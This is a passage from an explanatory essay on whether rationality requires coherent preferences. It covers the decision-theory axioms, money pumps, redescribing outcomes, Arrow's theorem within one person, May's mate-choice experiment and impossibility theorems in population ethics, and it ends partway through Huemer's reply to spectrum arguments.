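The axioms rule out nearly every pattern of preferences, but they allow any outcome to be an agent's favourite. We can prove this by taking an agent who satisfies the axioms and swapping the utilities of her favourite outcome and any other outcome. Her new preferences still satisfy the axioms, and the other outcome is now her favourite.

1. Let u be the utility function of an agent who satisfies the axioms and likes outcome a best. Choose any other outcome b.
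2. Define a new function v that gives b the utility that a had, gives a the utility that b had, and leaves every other outcome as it was.
3. Any agent who ranks lotteries by their average v satisfies all four axioms, because the theorem holds for every function that assigns numbers to outcomes.
4. The highest value of v belongs to b, so this agent likes b best.

Applying the exchange to Ruth produces someone who gives utility 10 to letting the secret out, 6 to the snub and 0 to keeping the secret without offending anyone. She is indifferent between a certain snub and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance that the secret gets out and a 40 per cent chance that it is kept and nobody is offended. Her preferences are exactly as coherent as Ruth's. Likewise, for every coherent agent who would accept a scratched finger to save the world, there is one who would make the opposite choice. Of the 120 transitive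 patterns for five options, each option comes first in 24.

The axioms constrain only the structure of an agent's preferences and don't even require those preferences to follow any general concern. Swapping just two outcomes out of thousands in a kind woman's preference ranking might make her kind in every case but one, and her preferences would still satisfy the axioms.

The proof assumes that the outcomes are logically unrelated, apart from excluding one another. This is reasonable if each outcome describes everything the agent cares about, but people often have preferences about less specific things. Suppose that a picnic must be either sunny or rainy. A picnic in unknown weather is then a lottery between a sunny picnic and a rainy one, so it can't have a higher utility than both. Swapping the labels "picnic" and "sunny picnic" could produce an agent who prefers a picnic to both a sunny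 picnic and a rainy one, which no utility function allows. The relabelling argument also can't rule out that an aim conflicts with something every agent has to want or believe, because it covers only the agent's ranking of outcomes.

### Does Nadia have a reason to change?

Suppose Nadia admits that her preferences form a cycle and asks why she should care. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has doubted that people have any reason to be coherent as such. When two attitudes clash, at least one usually lacks support, and he thinks the reason to drop it is that lack of support, not the clash. If the associate professorship is the better job, Nadia has a reason to stop preferring the full professorship to it, whatever she thinks of contract C. Humeans can't give this explanation, because they don't think any single preference is mistaken.

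Gustafsson uses the money pump as evidence that cyclic preferences are irrational. He doesn't claim that avoiding them is useful, and he allows that someone who has them may never meet an exploiter. So although the $60 looks like a reason that a Humean could accept, his argument doesn't answer Kolodny's doubt, even if it succeeds.

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace for AI Impacts, considers when the threat of loss would lead an agent to reform. Grace is writing about artificial agents, but the conditions also apply to Nadia. She has to be able to notice the cycle and change her preferences, and the danger of loss has to be serious enough to be worth her attention. She also has to see the loss as a reason to become more coherent, and Grace points out that she might not. Nadia's $60 paid for three exchanges, each of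 which was an improvement by her own preferences. It is unclear why she should judge the whole series by her preference for keeping money rather than by the three preferences that led her to spend it.

Nadia's critic can answer that she does prefer contract A to contract A with $60 less. To conclude that the series left her better off, she would have to add up the three improvements, and that step relies on transitivity, which her preferences violate. So she has lost in one clear sense. But this doesn't determine what she should change, because giving up any one of her three preferences would be enough to stop the dean.

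Grace expects that an agent that reforms its incoherent preferences will in practice stay close to where it started. An agent that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure such as twelve, and is much less likely to suddenly want to ride a dolphin. This is a prediction about how agents change, since the axioms would permit either outcome.

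## Can any pattern of preference be made coherent by describing its objects more finely?

Nadia could tell the dean that he has miscounted her options, because taking an assistant professorship instead of a full professorship is a different outcome from taking one instead of an associate professorship. If so, one of these outcomes can come at the top of her ranking and the other at the bottom, and her preferences no longer form a cycle. This sounds like an excuse from Nadia, but Broome devised an example in which distinguishing outcomes this way looks reasonable.

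### Maurice's holidays

Maurice can stay at home, visit Rome or go mountaineering. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) sets out his preferences and his reasons for them.

| Choice | Maurice prefers | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home | Visiting cities bores him |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
| Home or mountaineering | Mountaineering | Staying at home would be cowardly |

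Cowardice affects only the last choice, because Maurice thinks someone who picks Rome over the mountains is cultured rather than cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, but it is hard to see what he has done wrong.

The usual response is to split "staying at home" into two outcomes. Let H_R be staying at home when the alternative was Rome, and H_M be staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering. Maurice likes H_R, which involves no cowardice, and dislikes H_M. His ranking is then

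H_R > Rome > mountaineering > H_M,

which is transitive.

Mamou discusses a similar example from the economist Amartya Sen. A host offers a guest one of two desserts and keeps the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But when the choice is between the two apples, he politely takes the small one. His choices form a cycle if we record only which fruit he eats, but not if we also record when taking the big apple would be rude.

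### The emptiness problem

Broome saw that this strategy can also make preferences that seem irrational coherent. Filipović gives the example of Herb, an investor who cares only about his returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. His only explanation is that he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer and likes it when Renault is. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer" and "Fiat when Renault is on offer", as we split "home", his preferences become transitive too.

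The same can be done for any pattern of choices between pairs of options, as long as the agent is never indifferent.

1. Replace each option X with several outcomes of the form "X when the alternative is Y", one for each possible alternative.
2. Each new outcome now occurs in only one choice, and the agent either takes it or leaves it.
3. Rank every outcome that she takes above every outcome that she leaves, and order the outcomes within each group however you like.
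4. This ranking is transitive, and it agrees with all her choices.

With ten options, treating each option as a different outcome depending on which alternative it is paired with gives 90 outcomes, 45 chosen and 45 rejected. All 35 trillion possible patterns of pairwise choice then satisfy transitivity, compared with about one in ten million before the options were split. If any difference may split an outcome, transitivity rules out no pattern, which is the emptiness problem.

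Other axioms face the same problem. The man who violated independence can say that winning nothing is worse when he has turned down a certain $3,000, because he would regret his choice. Suppose $4,000 has utility 100, $3,000 has 75, winning nothing has 0, and winning nothing with regret has −50. An 80 per cent chance of $4,000 is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70, which is less than the 75 he gets for certain. His other choice offers no certain prize, so he would feel no regret if he won nothing. There, a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 is worth 20 and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 is worth 18.75. Both his preferences now maximise expected utility.

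### Broome's requirements of indifference

Broome proposed two remedies, which he thought amounted to the same condition. The first counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second lets an agent distinguish outcomes as finely as she likes but requires her to be indifferent between any two that don't differ in that way.

Either remedy makes Herb's preferences irrational, provided that the identity of the other share on offer is not a rational ground for preference. If we may not split "Fiat", his preferences are cyclic again. If we may split it, rationality requires him to be indifferent between the two versions, but he ranks one first and the other last. Maurice's preferences are not irrational if it really would be cowardly to refuse the mountains and stay at home, since a person can rationally want to avoid cowardice.

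The moderate Humean thinks that only combinations of preferences can be irrational, but a requirement of indifference prohibits a single preference. It forbids Herb to prefer one version of "Fiat" to the other, whatever else he wants. The requirement is also substantive, because to apply it we have to know how the outcomes differ and whether that difference is worth caring about. A Humean who refuses to make such judgements has to let Herb treat the two versions of "Fiat" as different outcomes, and then transitivity doesn't restrict Herb's choices at all.

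A requirement of indifference need not restrict anyone's aims much. The man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched is comparing two very different outcomes, so the requirement doesn't apply to him. But if Broome is right, we need more than coherence even to find fault with Herb.

It is also unclear which differences count. Broome says a difference justifies a preference if it changes how good the outcome is. Filipović tests this with a variant in which Maurice isn't worried about cowardice. If he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to visit some. Filipović argues that we can't tell whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse in the relevant sense until we decide whether Maurice may rationally treat the outcomes as different, which is what the appeal to goodness was supposed to settle. And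 if feeling silly counts, it is hard to explain why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat in certain company doesn't. A critic could answer that Herb cares only about returns, so by his own account his hatred is irrelevant. That answer works for Herb as Filipović describes him, but not for an investor who also wants to avoid the feeling.

Gustafsson, who defends the axioms, adopts a slightly different rule, on which outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The change matters if some things are so unlike that a rational person must have a preferential gap between them, meaning that they neither prefer one to the other nor are indifferent. Broome's rule would count such things as a single outcome because no preference between them is rational, whereas Gustafsson's counts them as different outcomes.

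Gustafsson's rule also raises a puzzle. Suppose you can taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with three, but not between one lump and two or between two and three. If you must be indifferent whenever you can't taste a difference, then under the rule one lump is the same outcome as two, and two is the same as three, yet one and three are different. Gustafsson replies that you can distinguish one lump from two indirectly, because only the one-lump cup tastes different from the three-lump cup.

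### Leaving the description to the agent

Mamou thinks Broome wrongly expects decision theory to determine how outcomes should be described. When a textbook describes a bet on the colour of a ball, it assumes that the gambler cares about the money and not about the colour. In general, the axioms apply to a description that already includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can't claim that both the three-outcome description and the four-outcome description meet this condition. His preferences are irrational if the first does, but not if the second does. Decision theory doesn't determine which description is correct, and on Mamou's view neither does moderate Humeanism.

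Mamou argues that we need to keep the two tasks apart to locate mistakes. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people considered a disease expected to kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But most also preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to the certainty that 400 would. The two choices are the same if only the number of deaths matters, so the usual verdict is that these people are inconsistent. Mamou points out that this verdict assumes that "saved" and "not dying" are equivalent for the people choosing.

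Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory might seem to avoid the problem, because in it the value of a broad description is an average of the values of the narrower ones it covers. If C means that staying at home (H) would be cowardly, then

value(H) = value(H without C) × P(not C, given H) + value(H with C) × P(C, given H).

Suppose the values are 10 for home without cowardice, 6 for Rome, 4 for mountaineering and 0 for home with cowardice. If half of Maurice's evenings at home would be cowardly, plain "home" is worth 5, which ranks it between Rome and mountaineering. When he chose home over Rome, he must have been thinking of home without cowardice. Mamou grants that Maurice failed to take "staying at home" at face value, but considers this a misunderstanding of the offer rather than irrationality.

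Filipović objects that if the agent decides how to describe the outcomes, Herb's preferences will count as coherent. Herb cares whether Fiat appears next to Renault or Volkswagen, so a description of everything he cares about will treat these as two different outcomes. His interests then determine both what the outcomes are and how he ranks them, and Filipović thinks such a process is unlikely ever to reveal irrational preferences.

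This is a little too pessimistic. Some people make cyclic choices without caring about the alternatives they turn down. Tversky's gamblers, for example, were almost certain that their preferences were transitive, and would probably have denied that a gamble becomes a different prize when it appears next to another one. Mamou's approach lets us criticise them because their choices don't fit their own account of what matters, but it gives us no grounds to criticise someone who sincerely cares about the comparison itself, however odd that concern is. Mamou also accepts that a Humean might still lose the argument over which descriptions are legitimate, so he has moved Broome's problem to an earlier stage without solving it.

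### Desired properties

The philosopher Philip Pettit thought that people want outcomes because of their properties. In Mamou's illustration, John wants to go to the cinema but knows that his mother will be disappointed if he doesn't spend the evening with her. The outing has a property he likes and one he dislikes. Pettit concluded that decision theory can't stand alone, because it needs an account of when two outcomes are the same, and that account has to come from our everyday understanding of people's desires.

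This seems to give the right result for Maurice. H_M has the property of being cowardly and H_R doesn't, and Maurice probably dislikes cowardice in other situations too. But "being on offer next to Volkswagen" is also a property, and Herb dislikes Fiat shares that have it. To exclude it, Pettit would need to restrict which properties count, perhaps to those the agent cares about in more than one kind of choice. Even then, an investor with a general hatred of seeing Italian and German companies side by side would meet this restriction.

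We also need a way to find out which properties someone desires. *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* defends the view that we reach satisfactory everyday explanations only indirectly, by inferring more basic attitudes from a pattern of preferences. If we infer Herb's hatred solely from the cycle it is supposed to excuse, it provides no independent check on his preferences. His other choices would be better evidence, but they would show only that the hatred is real, not that it is reasonable.

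### Dreier's imagined choices

The philosopher James Dreier tried to save a purely formal theory of rationality. He noticed that splitting an outcome creates preferences that nobody could act on. Maurice can't choose between H_R and mountaineering, for instance, because if mountaineering is the alternative, staying at home is H_M. Dreier called such preferences non-practical, but he thought Maurice could still discover them by imagining staying at home without cowardice and asking himself whether he would like that more than mountaineering.

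The four outcomes make six pairs. Maurice's actual choices cover three of them: H_R over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over H_M. Transitivity then requires him to prefer H_R to mountaineering, Rome to H_M, and H_R to H_M. If he is never indifferent, he could make these three imagined choices in eight ways, and only one is transitive. So if Maurice would prefer mountaineering even to staying at home without cowardice (H_R), his preferences are irrational after all. Dreier can reach this verdict without deciding whether cowardice is worth avoiding.

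Mamou replies with Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to staying at home, and she loves Rome even more than skiing. But she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home, so she prefers home to Rome. Nothing suggests that she would prefer H_R to the mountains, yet her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Dreier could answer that we should split "Rome" in her case, and ask whether she would prefer Rome without homesickness to staying at home. Mamou thinks it is too demanding to require agents to check every such comparison to count as rational. That may be so, but a demanding requirement can still be correct, and the example doesn't show that Dreier's formal test gives the wrong answer when applied to the right outcomes.

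Filipović's objection is more damaging. Herb can have the non-practical preferences that transitivity requires. He might well prefer Fiat-next-to-Renault to Volkswagen, and also to Fiat-next-to-Volkswagen. The proof that any pattern of choices fits some transitive ranking shows that an agent can always have such preferences, so no pattern of choices is irrational by itself. Dreier answers that whether an action is rational depends on the preferences behind it, including ones the agent can't act on. Two people could then make identical choices, one rationally and one not. Transitivity remains a requirement on an agent's preferences as a whole, but Dreier has conceded Broome's main point, that a Humean has to allow any pattern of practical preferences.

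### Does a finer description stop a money pump?

Suppose Maurice has a place on a mountaineering trip. He pays a dealer a small fee to exchange it for a trip to Rome, and another to exchange Rome for staying at home. The dealer then offers him the mountains again. Refusing would now be cowardly, so Maurice pays a third fee to get his original place back, even though his preferences among the four outcomes are transitive throughout.

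Broome compares the dealer to someone who steals Maurice's shirt and sells it back to him. By renewing the offer, the dealer turns Maurice's H_R into H_M, which Maurice likes much less, and people can be robbed without being irrational. Filipović answers that the dealer needs no unfair advantage, such as knowing something that Maurice doesn't. He argues that if people with transitive preferences can lose money this way, the threat of such losses can't justify transitivity.

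Maurice would avoid this series of trades if he knew about it in advance, but he might still pay in a money pump that works on people who think ahead. Suppose he is at home and the dealer will make up to three offers.

| Offer | If Maurice accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He pays $20, stays at home and gets no more offers | The dealer makes offer 2 |
| 2 | He goes to Rome at no charge | The dealer makes offer 3 |
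| 3 | He goes mountaineering at no charge | He stays at home at no charge |

Maurice knows that he would accept offer 3 to avoid being a coward. Since he prefers Rome to the mountains, he would then accept offer 2. So offer 1 is a choice between Rome and paying $20 to stay at home without refusing the mountains. If he doesn't think that paying to avoid the question is itself cowardly, and he likes H_R enough, he will pay.

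He has paid $20 to stay where he was. But if he had refused all three offers, he would have ended up with H_M, so he could not have had H_R for free. A money pump is supposed to make people pay for something they could have kept for nothing, and by his own description he hasn't done that. Gustafsson acknowledges more generally that once outcomes include information about the rest of the decision problem, some of the decision problems that money pumps rely on may no longer be possible.

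Maurice can therefore answer the charge of irrationality by redescribing the outcomes, although he still loses $20. But Nadia can do the same, by saying that keeping her contract after refusing a better-paid one is a different outcome from keeping it without hearing the offer. If every such distinction is legitimate, no money pump can show that anyone's preferences are irrational.

Gustafsson avoids this result by limiting what people may rationally care about. Once Nadia can no longer keep her first contract for free, that lost opportunity is a sunk cost, and he thinks it irrational for her to give it any weight for its own sake. But he thinks it is rational to care about fairness. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it but prefers to toss a coin, and when the coin favours Abigail,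 she prefers to give Abigail the treat. Gustafsson allows her to distinguish a fair award from an unfair one. He admits that such restrictions depart from a purely formal decision theory.

So the leading defence of money pumps needs the kind of substantive judgement that Broome said a Humean could not make. In *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, Filipović (2023) similarly argues against Mamou that a Humean must either accept Broome's conclusion or stop using money pumps to justify the axioms. A Humean who takes the second course could defend the principle that preferences should be transitive as intuitively obvious, but it is much less obvious that they should be transitive under whichever description of the options turns out to be correct.

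### Keeping the options broad

In the later paper, Filipović suggests no longer splitting outcomes by what the agent turned down. Staying at home would be a single option, and Maurice's fear of cowardice would be one of his reasons for ranking it as he does. Some splits would remain. For example, $100 that an agent stole differs from $100 that she received as a gift, because she can have either one whatever the alternatives were. On this view Maurice's preferences really are intransitive, and Filipović concludes that rationality does not require transitivity in every situation.

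Economists often describe outcomes just as broadly but keep transitivity. Schwarz objects that this misrepresents what people value, since they care, for example, about what is left for somebody else. This objection applies less to Filipović's proposal because it lets people act on such concerns, even when their preferences then form a cycle.

The proposal still needs a way to tell Maurice from Herb. Filipović draws on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who judges decision rules by standards such as accuracy and efficiency in a particular environment. If Maurice finds all three holidays acceptable, he can take the first one on offer and avoid cycling between them. But under this rule he would stay at home whenever that option came first, even if he had to refuse the mountains, so the rule protects him from the dealer by ignoring the preferences he was trying to defend. It is also unclear what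 would make a choice of holiday accurate, unless some holidays are better for Maurice than others regardless of what he prefers.

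## Which combinations of plausible values are provably inconsistent?

Maurice's preferences form a cycle because a different concern decides each choice. But a person can also form a cycle by applying the same values in the same way every time. Suppose someone judges three options, x, y and z, by three criteria that rank them in rotated order.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
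| First | x | y | z |
| Second | y | z | x |
| Third | z | x | y |

Suppose an agent judges three options by three criteria, and prefers one option to another if it does better on most of the criteria. From best to worst, the first criterion ranks the options x, y, z, the second y, z, x, and the third z, x, y. The agent then prefers x to y (first and third criteria), y to z (first and second) and z to x (second and third). Each criterion gives a transitive ranking, and going with the majority seems sensible, but together they produce a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered the same pattern among voters in 1785, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains.

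### May's experiment

The mathematician Kenneth May suspected that this happens inside individual minds. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), he used the idea to argue that utility theory cannot describe many people's economic preferences even approximately. *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (Moscati, 2004) describes the experiment behind the argument. May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, beauty and wealth. The partners ranked x, y, z in intelligence, y, z, x in beauty, and z, x, y in wealth. The students saw only two partners at a time and could not call them equal.

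Seventeen students, or 27 per cent, made choices that formed a cycle. All 17 chose x over y, y over z and z over x, as they would if they picked whichever partner was better in two out of three respects.

Some critics blamed the result on the students having no way to express indifference. Someone who gives the three criteria equal weight, and knows only how each criterion ranks the partners, could reasonably regard all three partners as equally good. But if indifferent students had chosen at random, they should have produced the reverse cycle about as often, and none did. Simple error is harder to rule out, because a student who ranked the partners x, y, z and made one mistake, when comparing x with z, would have made the same three choices.

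To test for error, the sociologist Arnold Rose had 74 students judge the more serious crime in every pair from a list of 13, and repeated the test two months later. More than 90 per cent of the cycles in the first run did not recur in the second, and the rest involved crimes that the students had initially rated as very close. Rose concluded that nearly all the cycles came from carelessness or random choice. But he didn't choose the crimes to make criteria conflict, so his result doesn't show that May's students were careless.

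Wang, He and He also studied the choice of partners in *Transitive mate preferences*, where participants made repeated choices. They compared four models of choice that require transitive preferences with four that don't, and overall the transitive models fitted the choices better. So cycles of May's type are possible, but may be uncommon when nobody has arranged the options to produce them.

### Arrow's theorem within one mind

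A person who wants to avoid cycles might look for a better way to combine criteria than counting them. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. His theorem was about societies combining their members' preferences, but May saw that it also applies to one person combining several criteria. D'Ambrosio and Hedden state it in *Multidimensional Adjectives* for any concept with several dimensions, such as health or goodness.

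| Condition | What it requires of the method |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | It gives a result however the criteria rank the options. |
| Ordering | The overall ranking is complete and transitive. |
| Weak Pareto | If every criterion ranks x above y, x comes above y overall. |
| Independence | The overall comparison of x and y depends only on how the criteria compare x and y. |
| No dictator | No single criterion prevails whenever it favours one option over another. |

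If there are at least three options and a finite number of criteria, no method that uses only each criterion's ranking of the options can satisfy all five conditions.

Every familiar method violates at least one of the conditions. Majority rule violates ordering. Alice, the house buyer who puts cost before everything else, violates non-dictatorship. That would be objectionable in a society, but in one person it only means that one criterion has absolute priority. Awarding points for first, second and third place violates independence, because moving z up or down on one criterion can change how x compares with y.

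Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that a method which gives up transitivity but satisfies Arrow's other conditions will in some case produce a cycle that runs through every option. A person facing such a cycle cannot even eliminate the worst option and choose among the rest. Giving up only the transitivity of indifference doesn't help much either. Allan Gibbard proved that some group of criteria must then control the ranking, and each criterion in the group can veto any preference that goes against it.

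Ruth Chang questions a version of the Pareto condition on which making an option better in one respect and no worse in any other always makes it better overall. She suggests that adding pleasure to a life can make it worse by unbalancing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz reply that the life has then become worse in a further respect, its balance. The reply works, but like Dietrich and List's hidden reasons, it could rescue the principle from any counterexample.

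Susan Hurley objected to applying the theorem to moral values. Unrestricted domain requires a method to handle every combination of rankings. With three options, each criterion can rank them in 13 ways if ties count, so three criteria can combine in 13³ = 2,197 ways. Voters can change their minds, but Hurley pointed out that a moral criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way. If kindness ranks telling the truth below keeping quiet in Ruth's situation, a method doesn't have to handle the opposite ranking.

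Other theorems avoid this objection by considering only one combination of rankings. They replace independence with neutrality, which requires that if each criterion ranks one pair of options the same way it ranks another, the overall rankings of the two pairs must also match. But a person has good reason to reject neutrality. She may let intelligence outweigh beauty when one potential partner is brilliant and the other dull, but not when they differ only slightly in intelligence.

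### Comparable weights

Arrow's proof depends on ignoring the size of such differences. Suppose one of May's students can score the partners so that a point of intelligence is worth as much to her as a point of beauty or wealth.

| Partner | Intelligence | Beauty | Wealth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| y | 6 | 8 | 1 | 15 |
| z | 2 | 5 | 7 | 14 |

The criteria still rank the partners in rotated order, but the student now prefers x to y, y to z and x to z. Adding scores cannot produce a cycle, because each partner receives a single total. It also satisfies Arrow's other conditions, if independence is defined by the scores of x and y instead of their order.

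Amartya Sen showed that knowing the size of the differences within each criterion is not enough. If the student can't compare a gap in beauty with a gap in intelligence, she could equally well double all the beauty scores, just as we can measure the same length in different units. The totals would then become 18, 23 and 19, and y would come first instead of x. She needs to know how large a gap in beauty equals a given gap in intelligence.

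Philosophers who believe in several basic values disagree about where such a rate could come from. Michael Stocker suggests comparing a morning on the beach with a morning of philosophy by asking which would make for a better day. Chang calls a more comprehensive value, such as how good the day is, a covering value. Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that there is no universal scale and that people can compare options only by specific covering values, which may vary with their goals or current states. They note that Arrow's theorem then seriously limits individual choice.

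The criteria may also differ in how they can be measured. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, suggest that one pleasure might be twice as great as another, whereas we might only be able to rank experiences of beauty. Anna Khmelnitskaya proved that plausible requirements for combining such different scales are also inconsistent with one another. Hedden and Nebel think her theorem relies on too strict a view of how the scales limit the ways criteria can be combined, so they don't conclude that overall comparisons are meaningless.

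An exchange rate between values can be imprecise. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think that for most concepts with several dimensions, many sets of weights are acceptable and none is uniquely correct. If so, it may be indeterminate whether x is better than y, but each acceptable set of weights still gives a transitive ranking. A person with vague priorities can therefore avoid Arrow's result if she has some idea of how much one value counts against another.

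### A paradox about populations

Some inconsistencies remain even when we can measure and compare everything exactly. The best-known examples come from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Suppose a number represents each person's lifetime welfare, where any life above 0 is worth living and a life at 1 is only just worth living. The philosopher Michael Huemer compares three populations in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008).

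| Population | People and welfare | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | the same 1 million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | 100 million at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

The following four claims are all plausible.

- **Benign addition:** it is better if everyone who would exist anyway is better off and there are also extra people whose lives are worth living.
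- **Larger and more equal total:** if two populations are the same size, and one has both a higher total welfare and a more equal distribution, that one is better.
- **Transitivity:** "better than" is transitive, as preferences are supposed to be.
- **Denial:** Z is not better than A.

They cannot all be true:

1. A+ is better than A, by benign addition. The original million people each gain a point, and the 99 million others have lives worth living.
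2. Z is better than A+, by the claim about totals. Both populations contain 100 million people, and Z has a higher total, which everyone shares equally.
3. So Z is better than A, by transitivity.
4. This contradicts the denial.

Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who discovered this type of paradox, used the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. In his original version, the first group's welfare stays the same when the extra people are added. In *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, Rocché therefore states the first principle as the claim that A+ is at least not worse than A.

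Anyone who thinks some options can't be compared, like the wedding album and the Fabergé egg, can resist that version. A+ might be neither better nor worse than A, and Z might be better than A+ without being better than A. Huemer blocks this response by giving the original million an extra point of welfare, which makes it plausible that A+ is better than A. Someone who still thinks A and A+ are not comparable has to reject benign addition.

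### Any three of the claims are consistent

Any three of the four claims are consistent, because for each set of three, some view satisfies all three. The table gives each population's score on four views, with all scores except the averages in millions.

| View | A | A+ | Z | Claim it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 100 | 200 | 300 | Denial |
| Average utilitarianism | 100 | 2 | 3 | Benign addition |
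| Critical-level utilitarianism, with a level of 5 | 95 | −300 | −200 | Benign addition |
| Priority for welfare above 50 | 50 | 51 | 0 | Larger and more equal total |

Total utilitarians rank populations by the sum of everyone's welfare, so they accept that Z is best. Huemer defends this conclusion, arguing that the intuition against it is probably distorted and that theories designed to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion have even less intuitive consequences.

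Average and critical-level utilitarians reject benign addition. Critical-level utilitarians subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding (Kowalczyk 2020, *Persons, Populations, and Value*). With a critical level of 5, each of the 99 million extra people in A+ contributes 1 − 5 = −4, even though their lives are worth living.

Kowalczyk argues against both views using an example from Broome. Suppose we can save a premature baby, but only by reducing her sibling's standard of living. Now suppose the baby doesn't exist yet, but we can create her by reducing her sibling's standard of living by the same amount. If the baby in the first case has existed for only a moment, the two cases are almost identical, but a critical-level utilitarian deducts 5 for creating a life and nothing for prolonging one. This difference doesn't shrink, however briefly the baby has existed. Kowalczyk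 extends transitivity to infinite series of comparisons and uses this to argue that adding a good life always makes things better.

One view compares populations first by how much welfare people have above 50, and uses total welfare only to break ties. This resembles John Stuart Mill's suggestion that no quantity of lower pleasures can make up for the loss of higher ones. The view satisfies benign addition, because making people better off and adding good lives never reduces the welfare above 50 and always increases the total. But it ranks A+ above Z, since nobody in Z has more than 3. Under this view, a gain for one very happy person can outweigh gains for any number of people who stay below 50.

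The remaining option is to reject transitivity. The philosopher Larry Temkin proposes that an outcome's value can depend on what we compare it with. When we compare A+ with A, the inequality in A+ is unobjectionable, because it comes from adding people and makes nobody worse off, but the same inequality counts against A+ when we compare it with Z. On this view, A+ can be better than A, and Z better than A+, while A is better than Z.

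### What Arrhenius's theorems add

A critic might think that benign addition is simply a bad principle and that the paradox disappears without it. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of impossibility theorems that make this response much less attractive, because they rely on weaker conditions. One of his later theorems uses these five, put informally:

| Condition | Requirement |
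|---|---|
| Egalitarian dominance | If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better. |
| Non-extreme priority | A slight gain for one person doesn't outweigh a very large gain for some sufficiently large number of others. |
| Non-elitism | A slight loss for one better-off person can be made up for by raising enough worse-off people to that person's new level. |
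| Weak non-sadism | There is some number of lives, at some level of suffering, such that adding them is no better than adding any number of lives worth living. |
| Weak quality addition | Adding some group of very happy people is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living. |

No transitive ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. None of them requires that adding a happy person makes an outcome better, so an average utilitarian can no longer avoid the inconsistency by rejecting benign addition.

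Average utilitarianism violates weak non-sadism. Starting from A, adding 99 million people at welfare 1 reduces the average to 1.99, while adding a million people at −50 reduces it only to 25. An average utilitarian must therefore prefer adding the suffering people. A critical-level utilitarian with a level of 5 must too, because the first addition contributes −396 million and the second only −55 million. Total utilitarians violate weak quality addition instead. Those who give priority to welfare above 50 violate non-elitism at the boundary, where a slight loss takes someone from just above 50 to just below it.

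The theorem assumes that a finite number of slight losses can lead from a very high level of welfare to a very low one. A defender of higher goods could reply that one of the losses that look slight is actually enormous. Arrhenius has also restated his results in terms of what a person ought to choose, so anyone who rejects the transitivity of "better than" must still explain why the corresponding claims about choice don't conflict.

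### Spectrum arguments against transitivity

Temkin and Stuart Rachels think there are independent reasons to doubt that "better than" is transitive. One of Rachels's examples is a series of a hundred experiences that starts with a year of the most horrific torture. Each later experience lasts twice as long as the one before, but the pain is slightly less intense. The last is 2⁹⁹ years of barely noticeable discomfort.

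In a sequence of painful experiences that runs from torture to mild discomfort, each hurts almost as much as the one before it and lasts twice as long. Most people judge each experience to be worse than the one before it. By transitivity, the mild discomfort would be worse than the torture, but most people think the torture is worse. Temkin's explanation is that duration matters a great deal when two pains are similarly intense, but much less when one is agony and the other is hardly noticeable.

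Temkin also describes a case about spreading burdens. Suppose we can inflict either 1,000 days of pain on one person or one day on each of 1,010 people. Spreading the pain seems better, even though it adds ten days in total. But suppose we face this choice 1,000 times, with a different person facing the 1,000 days each time and the same 1,010 people sharing the pain whenever we spread it. If we always spread it, all 1,010 people suffer for 1,000 days, whereas only 1,000 people suffer that much if we never do.

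The case counts against transitivity only if spreading the pain is better no matter how much pain the others already face. This condition resembles von Wright's principle of amplification. Someone might prefer to spread a burden among people who are otherwise comfortable but not among people who already face 999 days of pain. That person can hold both preferences and judge the final result worse without inconsistency.

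Huemer replies to Rachels and Temkin that transitivity is among the most intuitive principles in ethics. He thinks "better than" means "has more goodness than", and that how much goodness something has doesn't depend on what we compare it with. If so, betterness is transitive for the same reason "greater than" is for numbers. Temkin would reject the second claim, so the argument mostly shows where they disagree.

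Huemer also has an argument that doesn't assume transitivity. He divides the hundred pains into odd-numbered and even-numbered groups, and supposes that someone has to undergo all the pains in one group.

1. Replace pain 1 with pain 2, pain 3 with pain 4, and so on up to replacing 99 with 100. Each replacement is worse, so the even group seems worse than the odd group.
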